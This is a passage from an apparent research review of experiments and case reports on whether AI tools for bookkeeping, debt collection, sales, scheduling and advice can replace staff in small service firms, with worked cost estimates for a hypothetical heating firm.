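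The time saving of 8.5% is more modest. It comes to about 3.4 hours in a 40-hour week, so an office with two bookkeepers would free less than one working day a week between them. The accountants spent the saved time on client communication and checking rather than going home earlier.

The underlying figures, quoted by the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025), put the average closing time at two weeks plus 7.6 days, or 21.6 days. Closing 7.5 days sooner cuts that by about 35%, to 14.1 days. The heating firm's owner would learn in mid-March, instead of a week later, that the firm lost money in February. That helps the owner but may not reduce what the outside bookkeeper charges.

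Neither the survey nor the records show that AI caused these differences, because the accountants and firms chose to use it. An office that adopts new software early may also have better-organised clients and younger staff, and might close its books sooner with any software. Choi and Xie (2025, *Human + AI in Accounting*) give this self-selection in the trial's public registration as one reason for adding an experiment in which a coin flip decides who gets AI help with tasks such as sorting transactions and reconciling accounts.

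That experiment is too small to support the headline figures. The registration planned for 50 accountants with AI and 50 without. By a standard calculation, a trial of that size reliably detects only differences larger than about half a standard deviation, and the differences must be larger still if colleagues in the same team resemble one another. The abstract calls the result a pilot and uses it only for a claim about AI errors.

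The software attaches a confidence score to each suggestion, and the records show that more experienced accountants stepped in more when the score was low. Owners who keep their own books see the same scores, but those who aren't accountants may not know what could be wrong with an entry. The tool's benefit would then depend on the accounting skill they were trying to stop paying for.

### Invoicing

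Sending an invoice needs no experiment, since ordinary software has done it for years. Getting a late customer to pay is harder, and here there is a large randomised test, though of consumer loans and not of business invoices. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied an online lender in China that used both human and AI callers to chase missed payments. (The lead economist is James Choi of Yale, not the Choi of the accounting study.)

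The AI in this case replaced the caller completely for as long as it had the debt. It understood the borrower's speech, sorted each reply into one of seven categories and answered from a script, in a voice that was easy to recognise as synthetic. The lender set up two comparisons, one on purpose and one by accident:

- Each month it took a random 10% of larger debts from borrowers who were late for the second time. AI called half of them from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and people took over on day six. People called the other half throughout.
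- It left nearly all debts of 300 yuan (about $42) or less to AI permanently, while people took over larger ones by day six. Borrowers just under and just over the limit are otherwise alike, so comparing them shows what permanent AI calling does.

The table gives the difference in money collected, as a percentage of the overdue payment and adjusted for how soon it arrived.

| Days after the due date | AI for four days, then people, against people throughout | Small debts left to AI, against people from day six at the latest |
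|---|---|---|
| 2 | −9 points | −4 points |
| 30 | −0.8 points | −9 points |
| 360 | −0.7 points | about −5 points |

AI alone did clearly worse than people. When AI called first and people took over, results were initially much worse, with a gap of 12 points on day five. People closed nearly all of that gap within days, but a small part of it never closed. Borrowers whom AI had called first were also one to two percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next twelve payments, which suggests that the call had hurt their general attitude to the lender.

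Choi and colleagues looked for the cause in the first call each borrower answered. Conversations with the AI lasted 28 seconds on average, compared with 47 with a person. Borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise the AI that they would pay, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word the same day. The AI also called less often, but that explains less than a fifth of the shortfall on the first day. Most of the shortfall seems to arise because people feel less bound by a promise to a machine.

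Better software didn't change the total collected much. One series of upgrades raised what the AI collected in its first five days by about three points, but the human callers who took over then collected less because the people who were easy to collect from had already paid. An owner who uses AI for the first reminder should likewise expect the remaining customers to be the ones who argue.

For the lender, AI compares better with human callers once their salaries are subtracted. On that basis, AI alone did worse than people on the smallest debts for about eight months, after which the gap was no longer statistically significant. AI followed by people roughly matched people alone when every debt counted equally, but it stayed slightly behind when larger debts counted for more.

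Suppose the heating firm has $20,000 in overdue invoices and lets AI make the first round of calls before the office worker takes over. If the 0.7-point gap applied, the firm would collect $140 less over the year. That is a little under six hours of her wages, so the arrangement pays if it saves her more time than that. Leaving all the calls to AI would cost about $1,000 on the same invoices, or 40 hours of her wages.

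The loan figures probably exaggerate the loss for a heating firm. The borrowers in the experiment had interest rates around 24% and had already missed at least one payment, and many needed persuading. A homeowner who hasn't paid for a boiler repair has often just forgotten. Among the small debts, AI's long-run shortfall narrowed to about two points for borrowers with high credit scores, who Choi and colleagues think mainly needed reminding. The scripted AI of 2021 and 2022 was also far cruder than current voice agents. It is unclear whether a more natural voice helps, because people who can no longer tell AI callers from human ones may start to treat every caller as a machine.

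There is some evidence for the opposite reaction. Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors* describes a study in 11 European countries in which people reacting to scripted collection calls felt less judged by an AI voice than by a person. A good customer embarrassed about a forgotten bill might prefer that, but it may also be why a bad payer finds the AI easy to ignore.

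AI can also help collect debts without talking to debtors. *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* reports a randomised experiment in the Netherlands in which software that made the calling decisions achieved higher repayment with fewer calls than human collection officers did. This matters to an agency with thousands of debtors, but the owner of the heating firm, with perhaps nine overdue invoices, can easily rank them without software. In an experiment by Karlan, Morten and Zinman, cited by Choi and colleagues, text reminders to borrowers raised repayment only when they named the bank manager who had served the borrower before. A small firm can apply this at no cost by putting the technician's name on an automatic reminder.

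### Marketing and sales

Selling by chatbot is the part of marketing with the most experiments. In an early one, Luo and colleagues (2019) tested chatbots on phone calls offering loan renewals. The chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones when customers didn't know they were talking to a machine. Telling customers at the start of the call cut purchases by more than 79.7%. A small firm whose customers know the owner personally can't easily hide that a machine is calling, and most such firms wouldn't want to.

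More recent results are more favorable to AI. In an experiment by Fang and colleagues (2025) on a large cross-border retail platform, a generative AI chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3%, with no increase in returns and no fall in ratings. The chatbot was compared with offering no chat, so the experiment shows that answering shoppers' questions raises sales, but not that AI answers them as well as a shop assistant would.

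*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports both of those results and also compares an AI agent, Javo, with human staff. The company behind the paper sells Javo. Between May and September 2026, it randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to see no agent, Javo or an agent built on a general-purpose model. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent. On 20 sites that had human chat staff, 11.26% of the people who chatted with Javo bought something, against 11.20% of those who chatted with staff. A conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with staff.

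The comparison with staff is the closest this field has to a test of replacement, but it calls for caution. The seller has an obvious interest in the result. The comparison also counts only visitors who chose to start a conversation, and people who open a chat with an AI assistant may differ from those who open one with a person, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike. Finally, the paper appeared before the end of the period in which it counts refunds.

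Very few small service firms could have taken part, because each site needed at least 20,000 visits a month and a catalogue that software could read. Four of the 100 were home services businesses, in trades such as heating and air conditioning, and for those Tannenbaum measured enquiries instead of sales. Suppose the heating firm's website gets 500 visits a month and 2% of them lead to a repair. A 10% improvement would add one repair a month, worth $150 after costs, which would cover little more than a cheap chat subscription.

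None of these experiments tested writing posts, offers and emails, which takes up most of a small firm's marketing time. The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues lists marketing advertisements among the tasks in which people become more productive with AI. It also reports that AI makes individuals' work more creative but makes different people's work more alike. If three heating firms in one town draft their offers with the same tool, each owner may be pleased with the text, but customers may be unable to tell the three offers apart.

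#### Which workers gain, and who speaks first

A telemarketing experiment by Jia and co-authors, with 40 sales agents and 3,144 customers, found that AI helped the most skilled agents most. The opposite happened in customer service at Alibaba, probably because the work was divided differently. Alibaba's assistant on Taobao supplied answers that good agents already knew. In telemarketing, AI made the routine opening contact and passed interested customers to a sales agent, who handled the unscripted part of the conversation, where skill matters most.

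People also took over from a machine in Alibaba's test of the AI agent and in the lender's randomised test, but the customers' moods at the handover differed. The telemarketing customers had just shown interest, the borrowers had been pressed for money, and, in the worst cases, the Taobao customers had been through seven rounds without progress. An owner who wants AI to handle the first contact has the best chance with new enquiries, because those customers want something the firm sells. Complaints and old debts are better left to a person from the start, unless the sums are too small to justify a person's time.

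### Scheduling

A search found no controlled studies of AI agents taking bookings for clinics, restaurants or trade businesses. There are before-and-after reports from medical practices, one randomised trial of an AI that talks to patients about things other than bookings, and trials of older reminder systems.

The most detailed report comes from a private neurology practice in Florida with three neurologists and four other clinicians. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice* (Espinosa, Espinosa and Espinosa, 2026) compares the 90 days before the practice introduced a voice agent with the 86 days after. The queue of unanswered messages fell from more than 500 to fewer than 10, and the share of requests settled the same day rose from under 50% to over 90%. The estimated labour saving, based on a financial model, was $216,500 a year.

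These figures are hard to use. The practice studied itself without a comparison group, so the effects of other changes in the same months would be attributed to the agent. The saving is a projection, not an actual reduction in payroll. The practice reports 400 to 500 calls a day, all answered by the agent, but the agent's log contains about 64 conversations a day, and Espinosa and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also didn't check whether new patients who called came in. Most important for the question of replacement, the agent had no access to the appointment system, so it took down the details and staff made the bookings.

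*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes a similar case in primary care, where a call centre's AI agent came to handle more than half of the appointments made by phone. Fewer than 3% of patients refused to talk to it. The centre expanded from serving half of the organisation's practices to serving all of them without adding staff. AI seems to have replaced people on individual calls, while the staff stayed and took on more work. This report also lacks a control group, and a call centre serving many practices can move staff between queues, which a two-dentist practice can't.

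The closest controlled study is an outpatient clinic trial summarised in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*. It randomly assigned 2,185 patients either to a nurse alone or to a chatbot with a nurse standing by. Whenever the software detected low confidence in an answer, the nurse reviewed it at once. Patients rated the combination 3.91 and the nurse alone 3.39, and 2.4% showed negative emotions with the combination, against 7.8% with the nurse alone. The early handover may be why this went better than at Alibaba, where help arrived after the customer was angry. But the software missed six of the 40 answers that needed a nurse, and the analysis doesn't seem to have accounted for the small number of nurses (20). The trial also tested answering questions rather than booking appointments, and did not test the chatbot without a nurse.

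Comparisons of attendance rates can mislead without random assignment. *AI-augmented communication improves HIV PrEP initiation and persistence* reports that patients at an HIV prevention service who had exchanged messages with an AI tool kept 66.1% of their appointments, compared with 53.9% for other patients. People who answer a reminder probably meant to come anyway, so an unknown part of the 12-point gap would exist without any AI. PAIR Center's *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments* describes a randomised trial at Penn, in which the system rang patients at high risk of missing appointments and let them confirm, cancel or rebook from a menu. That technology is decades old, and a dental practice could buy it without any AI.

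#### Why missed-call figures don't settle it

Companies that sell voice agents usually base their case on how many calls firms miss. CallSphere's *Why Your Primary Care Clinic Keeps Missing Patient Calls in 2026*, a typical example, puts the share at a quarter to a third of all calls, citing unnamed studies, and treats each missed call as lost business. Even if that share is right, the owner still needs to know how many more jobs an agent would bring in.

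The difference can be large. Suppose the heating firm misses 70 calls a month on top of the 200 its office worker answers. At $150 a repair, a salesman could claim that those calls cost it $10,500. The next steps, again with invented numbers except for the agent's success rate, bring the figure down:

1. Half the missed calls come from suppliers, salespeople and customers with a question about an existing job, which leaves 35.
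2. Of those callers, 60% leave a message or ring again in the morning, so the firm really loses 14.
3. The agent handles 84% of them correctly, as a test agent did with single requests, which makes about 12.
4. A third of those callers go on to book a repair, so the firm gains four jobs, worth about $600.

That is still more than a $250 subscription, but it is about a seventeenth of the salesman's figure, and the firm would lose money if the agent won only one job instead of four. The estimate also assumes that the technicians have four free slots. An automatic text message after each missed call might win back some of the same customers for a few dollars, so a fair test would compare the agent with that as well as with voicemail.

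Some organisations avoid the problem by first using AI on a task where the loss is easy to see. KFF Health News describes the call centre of the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, which closes at five. Patients who wanted to cancel in the evening left messages that staff handled the next morning, and the cancelled slots stayed empty. The centre first used AI to take those cancellations. This is a case study rather than an experiment, but a dental practice that did the same could count its refilled slots within a month.

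A trade business could run a fair trial by flipping a coin each night to decide whether evening calls go to the agent or to voicemail, and then counting completed jobs. But a single business would have few jobs to count. If using voicemail every night would bring in ten jobs a month and using the agent fourteen, each month of the trial would yield about five jobs from voicemail nights and seven from agent nights, and the business would need roughly two years to tell that difference from luck. A supplier running the same trial across a hundred such customers could get the answer in about a week.

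## Experiments on one person against a team, and on whole firms

The most direct tests of whether one person with AI can do the work of a team have been in product development and advertising. Field experiments on a single function can't show this. Other researchers have randomised whole firms, mostly technology startups and, in one case, very small businesses in Kenya.

### One person with AI against two people

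In the summer of 2024, staff at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble took part in an experiment run as a one-day online workshop. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report the results for 791 professionals in *The Cybernetic Teammate*. They randomly assigned participants to work alone or in a pair, with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Each pair combined a research specialist with someone from the commercial side. Each person or pair worked on a real problem from their own part of the business and submitted one proposal, such as a new product or package. Expert judges scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

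| Who wrote the proposal | Proposals | Average quality, against one person without AI | Share ranked in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | – | 5.8% |
| Two people | 115 | +0.24 standard deviations (about 6%) | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 standard deviations (about 10%) | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 standard deviations (about 10%) | 15.0% |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations puts an average proposal ahead of about 64% of those written by one person without AI.

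One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the lone worker's true performance was between 0.09 standard deviations below the pair's and 0.35 above it. Each proposal took the pair two days of labour and the lone worker one.

AI helped pairs less than it helped people working alone, raising the pairs' scores by about 0.15 standard deviations, which isn't statistically significant. Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate, as an illustration only, that about 60% of a lone worker's gain came from AI doing what a colleague would have done, and the rest from help that pairs could use too.

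The most relevant result for a small-firm owner concerns people who rarely develop products in their jobs. Their proposals improved by 0.32 standard deviations when they worked alone with AI, but hardly improved when they worked in pairs without it (0.02, an imprecise estimate). The owner of the heating firm is in a similar position when writing an advertisement or reading a cash-flow report.

#### The very best proposals

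Only pairs with AI were clearly more likely than people working alone without AI to produce a top-10% proposal. The chance of producing one rose from 5.8% for a person working alone without AI to 7.7% for a person working alone with it, but that increase could easily be chance. Dell'Acqua and colleagues take the result for pairs as a sign that people and AI together may be especially good at producing exceptional work.

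The pair's advantage may simply come from having two people, without any special benefit from working together. If two people with AI had worked separately, each with a 7.7% chance of a top proposal, the chance that at least one succeeded would have been about 15%, the same as for the pair. Either way, an owner who works alone doesn't get this advantage. That matters less to a plumber writing invoices, which only have to be correct, than to a company looking for its next big product.

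People using AI were worse at choosing between ideas, a weakness that matters more to small firms. Participants wrote down five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people using AI. Their chosen ideas were still better on average, because all five were better to begin with. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that a chatbot tends to agree with its user, while a colleague is more likely to object.

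These pairs also pooled their knowledge to write a single document, which most teams in small service firms don't do. In the heating firm, the office worker adds little to the technicians' knowledge of boilers, but she answers the phone while they repair them. AI may replace a second opinion without replacing a second person who is available while the first is busy. An accountant with one junior is closer to the experiment, since the two might work through a client's problem together.

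### An AI partner that does some of the work

The chatbot at Procter & Gamble only gave advice and text. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested an AI agent that could work on the product itself. In October 2024 they recruited 2,234 Americans online and paired each of them at random with another person or with an agent running on GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes to make as many online advertisements as it could for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate pictures, but only a person could submit an ad.

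People with an AI partner produced 50% more ads per worker than people in human pairs, but fewer ads per team. According to *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), which uses the same experiment, the 1,258 people with AI partners made 7,266 ads, or 5.8 each. That leaves 3,758 for the human pairs, or about 7.7 per pair and 3.9 per person. At these rates, a firm that replaced one of two ad writers with the agent would halve the labour and get 25% fewer ads.

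Nobody in the experiment worked alone without AI, so the agent's contribution is unknown. It added nearly two ads if an unaided person would have made four in 40 minutes, and none if that person would have made six.

A separate group of people rated the ads on a seven-point scale. Text from the human–AI teams scored 0.32 points higher than text from human pairs, and their images scored 0.14 points lower. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. Click rates for the two kinds of ad differed by about 1%, with a margin of error of roughly 5% either way, so a large advantage for either kind is unlikely.

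Ju and Aral estimate that the better text raised the click rate by about 1%, so an ad that would have had 100 clicks would get 101. A difference that raters can see when they score the texts may be worth almost nothing to the business that pays for the ad.

People working with the agent also made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves and sent 56% more messages, most often instructions and suggestions. Those who kept their messages to the task made better ads, while those who chatted socially with the agent made fewer and worse ones. This is only a correlation, since nobody told participants how to talk to their partner, but an owner can easily try keeping messages to the task.

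The time saving is tiny for a small firm. An ad took about 6.9 minutes of human labour with the agent and 10.4 minutes with a human partner. If the heating firm needs ten ads a year, it would save 35 minutes. The participants weren't marketing professionals, and none of them had to decide whether advertising was worth the money.

### Why a faster task can leave the firm unchanged

A large gain on one task often produces a small gain for the firm. Suppose AI halves the 17 hours a month that the heating firm's office worker spends on invoices. She saves 8.5 hours, which is 8% of her time but only about 1% of the firm's total hours if the owner and the three technicians each work 160 hours a month. The firm repairs no more boilers than before, because the technicians' time limits how many it can repair. Separate experiments would correctly find a 50% saving in invoicing time and no effect on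 the firm's revenue.

A task can also go faster without shortening the process it belongs to. Nielsen, in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, describes FazeShift, a startup that automates the collection of customers' payments. The usual process had eight steps, with a clerk moving information between a spreadsheet, the accounting software, the bank's website and email. A tool that drafts the email still leaves the clerk to move all that information. FazeShift used AI for the whole sequence and left people to handle the exceptions. This example applies the reasoning in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* to a real process.

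Employment data show a similar gap. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* that AI strongly replaced labour in individual tasks but had only modest effects on total employment. Workers whose exposure was concentrated in a few tasks could shift their effort to others, and firms that adopted AI became more productive and needed more labour.

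### Startups that learned how others had reorganised

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) tested whether firms get so little from AI because they don't know where to use it, which the paper calls the mapping problem. The experiment took place in an online training programme for 515 high-growth startups around the world, with a median team of four people.

According to Nielsen, every startup in the experiment received about $25,000 of credit for AI services, access to leading models and weekly technical training, so the experiment did not compare firms that had AI with firms that didn't. Only the content of a weekly one-hour workshop differed. The control group studied general advice for new businesses, such as how to test an idea on customers. The treatment group studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI, with diagrams of the process before and after.

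That information had large effects:

- Treated firms found 44% more uses for AI, an average of 8.8 compared with 6.1.
- They completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to gain paying customers.
- Their revenue was 1.9 times as high.
- They expected to need 39.5% less outside investment, and their demand for labour didn't change.

Both groups had access to the tools, so access can't explain these results. Motivation may explain part of them, because workshops featuring successful AI companies could make founders more ambitious as well as better informed. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

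#### What 1.9 times the revenue means

The revenue figure is a poor guide to a typical firm, because most startups earn little or nothing and a few earn most of the total. The next table shows invented revenues for ten firms in each group, in thousands of dollars, from lowest to highest.

| Group | Revenue of each firm | Average | Middle firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 30 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
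| Treated | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 14, 70 | 9.5 | 1.5 |

The treated group's average is 1.9 times the control group's, but the median is the same in both groups. The two best firms account for nearly all of the difference in averages.

The real results partly follow this pattern. Kim and colleagues found the largest revenue gains at the 90th percentile and above. Treated firms were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, a difference Nielsen gives as 11 percentage points. Together, these figures imply that about 61% of control firms and 72% of treated firms had paying customers, so more than a quarter of treated firms still had none after the programme. Firms in the middle may have gained something, but an owner's sales are unlikely to double after a few workshops.

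The trial's registration gives another reason for caution, because Kim and colleagues listed revenue as a secondary outcome in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025). The primary outcomes were the number of AI uses, survival after six months, and an index of simple milestones, such as launching a product. A few very successful firms can't raise a milestone index the way they can raise average revenue, so the 18% rise in paying customers is a better guide to what happened to most firms.

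#### What the trial shows about staff

The registration defines labour demand by the job postings that founders expected to make, counting the different skills they were looking for, and capital demand by the investment they expected to need. Neither is a count of employees or of money raised, so the finding on labour does not establish Nielsen's reading that the workforce was the same in both groups and that AI caused no job losses.

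Even if the result is accurate, it has several possible explanations. Treated firms may have grown without extra staff, or the growth may have come too recently to affect hiring plans. The startups also had very few employees to lose.

One participant resembles the heating firm more than the rest. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a field services startup that turned the work of its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and collections staff into a sequence of AI modules. These are four of the roles that one part-time worker fills in the heating firm. Because the startup automated them together, it avoided having to keep a position for one remaining task. But this is a single example chosen to illustrate the trial, and the summary doesn't give the startup's error rates or profits or explain who deals with the exceptions.

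For most of the other startups, the extra output came from work that a plumber doesn't do. Nielsen reports that the rise in completed tasks was almost entirely in internal work such as writing code, building prototypes and making financial models. Sales outreach and meetings with investors didn't increase. An accounting office might gain in a similar way by developing new services, but a dental practice can't develop treatments and sell them online. The cheapest lesson is easier to apply, because an owner can ask three similar businesses how they have rearranged their bookings and invoices before paying for another tool.

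### An AI adviser for small business owners in Kenya

The Kenyan experiment involved ordinary small firms, including car washes, food stalls and poultry farms. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 owners through Facebook advertisements and gave a random half of them an AI adviser on WhatsApp, which nearly 90% of Kenyans use. The adviser ran on GPT-4 and was told to take account of Kenyan conditions and answer each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other owners received a business training guide, which almost nobody used. The researchers tracked revenue and profit through surveys, and 97% of the owners completed all four rounds after the adviser was introduced.

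The adviser made no detectable difference on average, but Otis and colleagues had planned in advance to compare owners whose businesses were doing better than the median before the experiment with those doing worse. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the adviser lowered the weaker owners' performance by nearly 10% and may have raised the stronger owners' by over 15%. The gap between the two groups is more certain than either figure.

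The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. The researchers write in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and spending more on advertising. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. One car-wash owner brought in a popular detergent and sold cold drinks to waiting customers, and an internet café owner rented out gaming accessories.

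A plausible suggestion from a chatbot can do harm. The heating firm keeps $150 of each $300 repair. If it cuts the price by 10%, it keeps $120 and needs 25% more repairs to earn the same money. At 160 repairs a month, that means 40 more, which its technicians probably couldn't fit in. A chatbot that doesn't know they are fully booked might still recommend the cut.

This pattern is the reverse of the one in customer service, where the least skilled workers gained the most. A support worker can send a correct answer to the customer almost unchanged, but an owner who receives twenty suggestions has to decide which ones fit, and weaker owners were apparently worse at that. The Procter & Gamble result on choosing ideas is similar. In both experiments, AI supplied better options, but people still had to choose among them.

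An owner-plus-AI firm depends heavily on that judgement, because no employee is there to object. An office worker who has heard customers complain about waiting times might tell the owner that advertising for more work is a bad idea. But the experiment tested only advice. A tool that enters receipts or books visits leaves the owner fewer open-ended choices, so AI bookkeeping would not necessarily lead to the same 10% loss.

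The setting also limits how far the results apply elsewhere. The median owner was 26 years old and had been in business for one year, and 80% had never used a generative AI tool. Monthly profits ranged from about $15 to $340 for most of the sample. Otis and colleagues finished collecting data in 2023, and a current AI adviser with access to a firm's accounts could check whether a price cut made sense. It is unknown whether weaker owners would then make better choices.

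### The trial nobody has run

A search found no completed trial that removed staff from small service firms, or replaced them with AI tools, and measured the results. Each experiment above tests part of the question.

| Experiment | What it compared | What it leaves open for a small service firm |
|---|---|---|
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | One person or two, with or without AI, for a day | Whether one person can cover two people's separate duties for a year |
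| Ju and Aral | A human partner or an AI partner, for 40 minutes | What a person would have done alone |
| Kim and colleagues | Information about reorganising around AI, or general business advice | Whether firms with existing staff could manage with fewer |
| Otis and colleagues | An AI adviser or a training guide | What happens when AI does the office work instead of advising the owner |

The closest trial under way, *AI Adoption* (Aristidou and colleagues, 2025), is a registered UK study of 300 to 400 small and medium-sized firms that attended an AI workshop in December 2025. One group receives a year's free access to paid AI tools, another receives the tools plus nine months of free consulting, and the rest get only the workshop. The outcomes include revenue and the number of employees, and the researchers will check the firms' own reports against the UK's official company register. *The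 impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*, a planned trial of 600 firms, will test whether AI tools and advice help informal businesses grow and register.

The UK trial will be valuable but probably can't settle whether AI replaces an office worker. It plans about 50 firms in each of the two groups with tools and about 200 in the group without. If the number of employees in such firms typically rises or falls by two a year, comparing 50 firms with 200 would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.9 of a person, which is more than the heating firm's whole office job (0.6 of a person). The trial also leaves staffing decisions to the firms, so a firm that keeps everyone may have had no reason to cut staff, or may have tried and found that it couldn't.

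Owners would not dismiss good employees for an experiment, but researchers could start with firms whose office worker has just resigned. They could choose half of these firms at random and offer them a year of AI tools with help setting them up, and offer the other half an equal sum towards hiring a replacement. They would need to follow both groups for at least a year, so that the trial covers the tax return and the winter rush. They would also need to record the owner's hours as well as profit, or a firm whose owner now works every evening would look like a success. The main difficulty would be finding enough firms. If one office worker in four leaves each year, a trial of 400 vacancies would need about 1,600 firms to sign up in advance.

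## Case reports from firms run by an owner with AI tools

Without a trial in small service firms, the closest evidence comes from owners who have handed office work to AI tools and described the result. Bullock gives the fullest account in *I Tested an AI Phone Receptionist for Three Months*, which covers a heating firm in Kent, England, that is a client of Bullock's marketing and AI business. Entrepreneur's *Small Business Owners Are Now Overseeing Entire Teams of AI Agents* retells a New York Times interview with Scott Bell, a bankruptcy lawyer. Nolan interviewed Dana Snyder, whose consultancy advises nonprofits on fundraising, and Maor Shlomo, a software founder.

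| Business | What AI took over | What people kept | Paid staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent heating firm | Answering calls that nobody could pick up, and booking visits | Repairs, callbacks, emergencies | Four engineers and no office staff; no change reported |
| Bell's law practice | Client intake, routine inquiries, sorting emails by urgency, organising financial documents | Reviewing the agents' decisions | Not stated |
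| Snyder's consultancy | Ideas for campaign names, messages to conference speakers, much of the advice itself | New ideas | Snyder is still the only full-time employee |
| Shlomo's Base44 | Sorting user feedback, testing the software, daily marketing posts | Customer support, night-time checks | Shlomo alone at first |

In these four cases, the owners never hired for the work, and none of the accounts mentions an office worker who lost a job. The Kent firm had no office worker to replace, and Snyder says her next AI agents will fill roles she would never have hired for.

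### A heating firm with nobody in the office

According to its call log, the Kent firm missed about a third of its calls in working hours and close to 80% in the evenings and at weekends. The working-hours calls were missed because every engineer was busy with a boiler. Bullock connected a voice agent to the owner's calendar and gave it a script for five common questions. For anything else, the agent took a message and texted the owner a summary. Setting it up took an afternoon, including an hour or two deciding what the agent must never promise, such as an exact price.

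Over 90 days the agent answered 61 calls that the firm would have missed. Of the callers, 43 booked on the spot, 12 got a callback from the engineers within a day, and six hung up when they realised they weren't talking to a person. The service cost an average of £212 a month, and Bullock estimates that a human answering service with the same hours would cost £300 to £500.

Bullock assumes that none of the missed callers would have come back without the agent, which exaggerates the gain. If 60% of the 43 would have, as in the earlier missed-call estimate, the agent won about 17 extra bookings in three months, at £37 each. That is still cheap for a boiler repair booking, so the service probably paid for itself.

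The bill doesn't match the call count, though. The plan cost £199 a month for up to 100 calls, plus £1.20 for each further call. An average of £212 implies about 32 extra calls over the three months, so the agent must have answered at least 130 calls, unless the bill included other charges. The uncounted calls may have been ones an engineer would otherwise have picked up. Bullock doesn't report how those went.

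The failures are the most useful part of the account:

- Callers with complaints wanted to be heard, but the agent kept steering them back to booking a visit, which made them angrier.
- The agent sometimes took an elderly caller's pause for the end of a sentence and cut in.
- When a customer's boiler was leaking onto the carpet, the agent followed the full calendar literally and didn't treat the call as urgent.

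Bullock addressed the last problem with a rule that sends any call containing "leak", "no heat" or "emergency" straight to the engineer on duty. The rule fixed most of the bad experiences, but it misses a caller who says "I can smell gas". An owner who copies the idea needs a longer list, and can find the words customers use to describe emergencies in old messages.

Bullock doesn't name the owner or the product or give dates, so nobody else can check the figures. Bullock also sells help with setting up tools like this one, so the admitted failures, which make that service harder to sell, are more credible than the 70% booking rate.

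### The lawyer and the consultant

Bell's practice suits automation unusually well because, as he told the New York Times, much bankruptcy work is filling in forms. He uses OpenClaw, a platform where the owner sets a goal and AI agents divide it into tasks. Over time he let the agents judge which emails were urgent, prepare preliminary case summaries and ask clients follow-up questions directly. He said they finished hours of administrative work in minutes, sometimes faster than he could follow.

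The account gives no error rate, no cost and no figure for the hours Bell spends checking. Sorting emails by urgency is the riskiest task he delegated. If an agent marks a court notice as routine, Bell may not see it until a deadline has passed. A small accounting office would face the same risk with letters from the tax authorities.

Snyder automated client work instead. With no technical background, she spent six months using Replit's AI coding tools to build a platform that takes a nonprofit through setting up a monthly giving programme. It now serves most of her clients, including organisations that couldn't afford a consultant, and has reduced the hours she has to sell. A plumber couldn't do the same, because software can't repair a boiler, but an accountant could build something similar for clients with simple tax affairs. Snyder's account doesn't cover her invoicing or bookkeeping,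 and although she is the only full-time employee, she may also use part-time help and contractors.

Other owners use the tools without handing over a role to them. At an event hosted by OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, Larissa Guetter showed how she uses it for a morning briefing and for advice on making her company, the ATV Big Air Tour, easier for AI search tools to find. People still perform the company's quad-bike stunts, at 26 events a year.

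### Going back to people

Shlomo also built a customer support bot for Base44, then shut it down after two weeks. He found that he needed to read the support tickets himself to know what was happening with his product. The owner of a heating firm similarly learns from complaints, for example that one technician keeps arriving late, and may miss such problems once an AI agent handles every complaint.

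Base44 wasn't a one-person company for long either. It launched in February 2025 and sold to the website company Wix for $80 million that June, when TechCrunch reported that it had eight employees. In the early months Shlomo set alarms for every two to three hours through the night to check that the servers were running, and one alarm let him catch a failure within ten minutes. He sold partly because he lacked the marketing expertise he needed.

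The best-known reversal was at a much larger company, the Swedish payments firm Klarna. In February 2024, Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that putting cost first had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. Klarna kept the assistant, however, and by late 2025 it estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents.

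Klarna could correct its mistake by rehiring some people while the rest of its service kept running. A heating firm that lets its only office worker go can't make a partial correction like this. By the time the owner changes his mind, she may have another job, and the firm will have lost her knowledge of which customers pay late. Keeping her on the same hours while the firm tries the tools costs more at first, but lets the owner return to the old arrangement.

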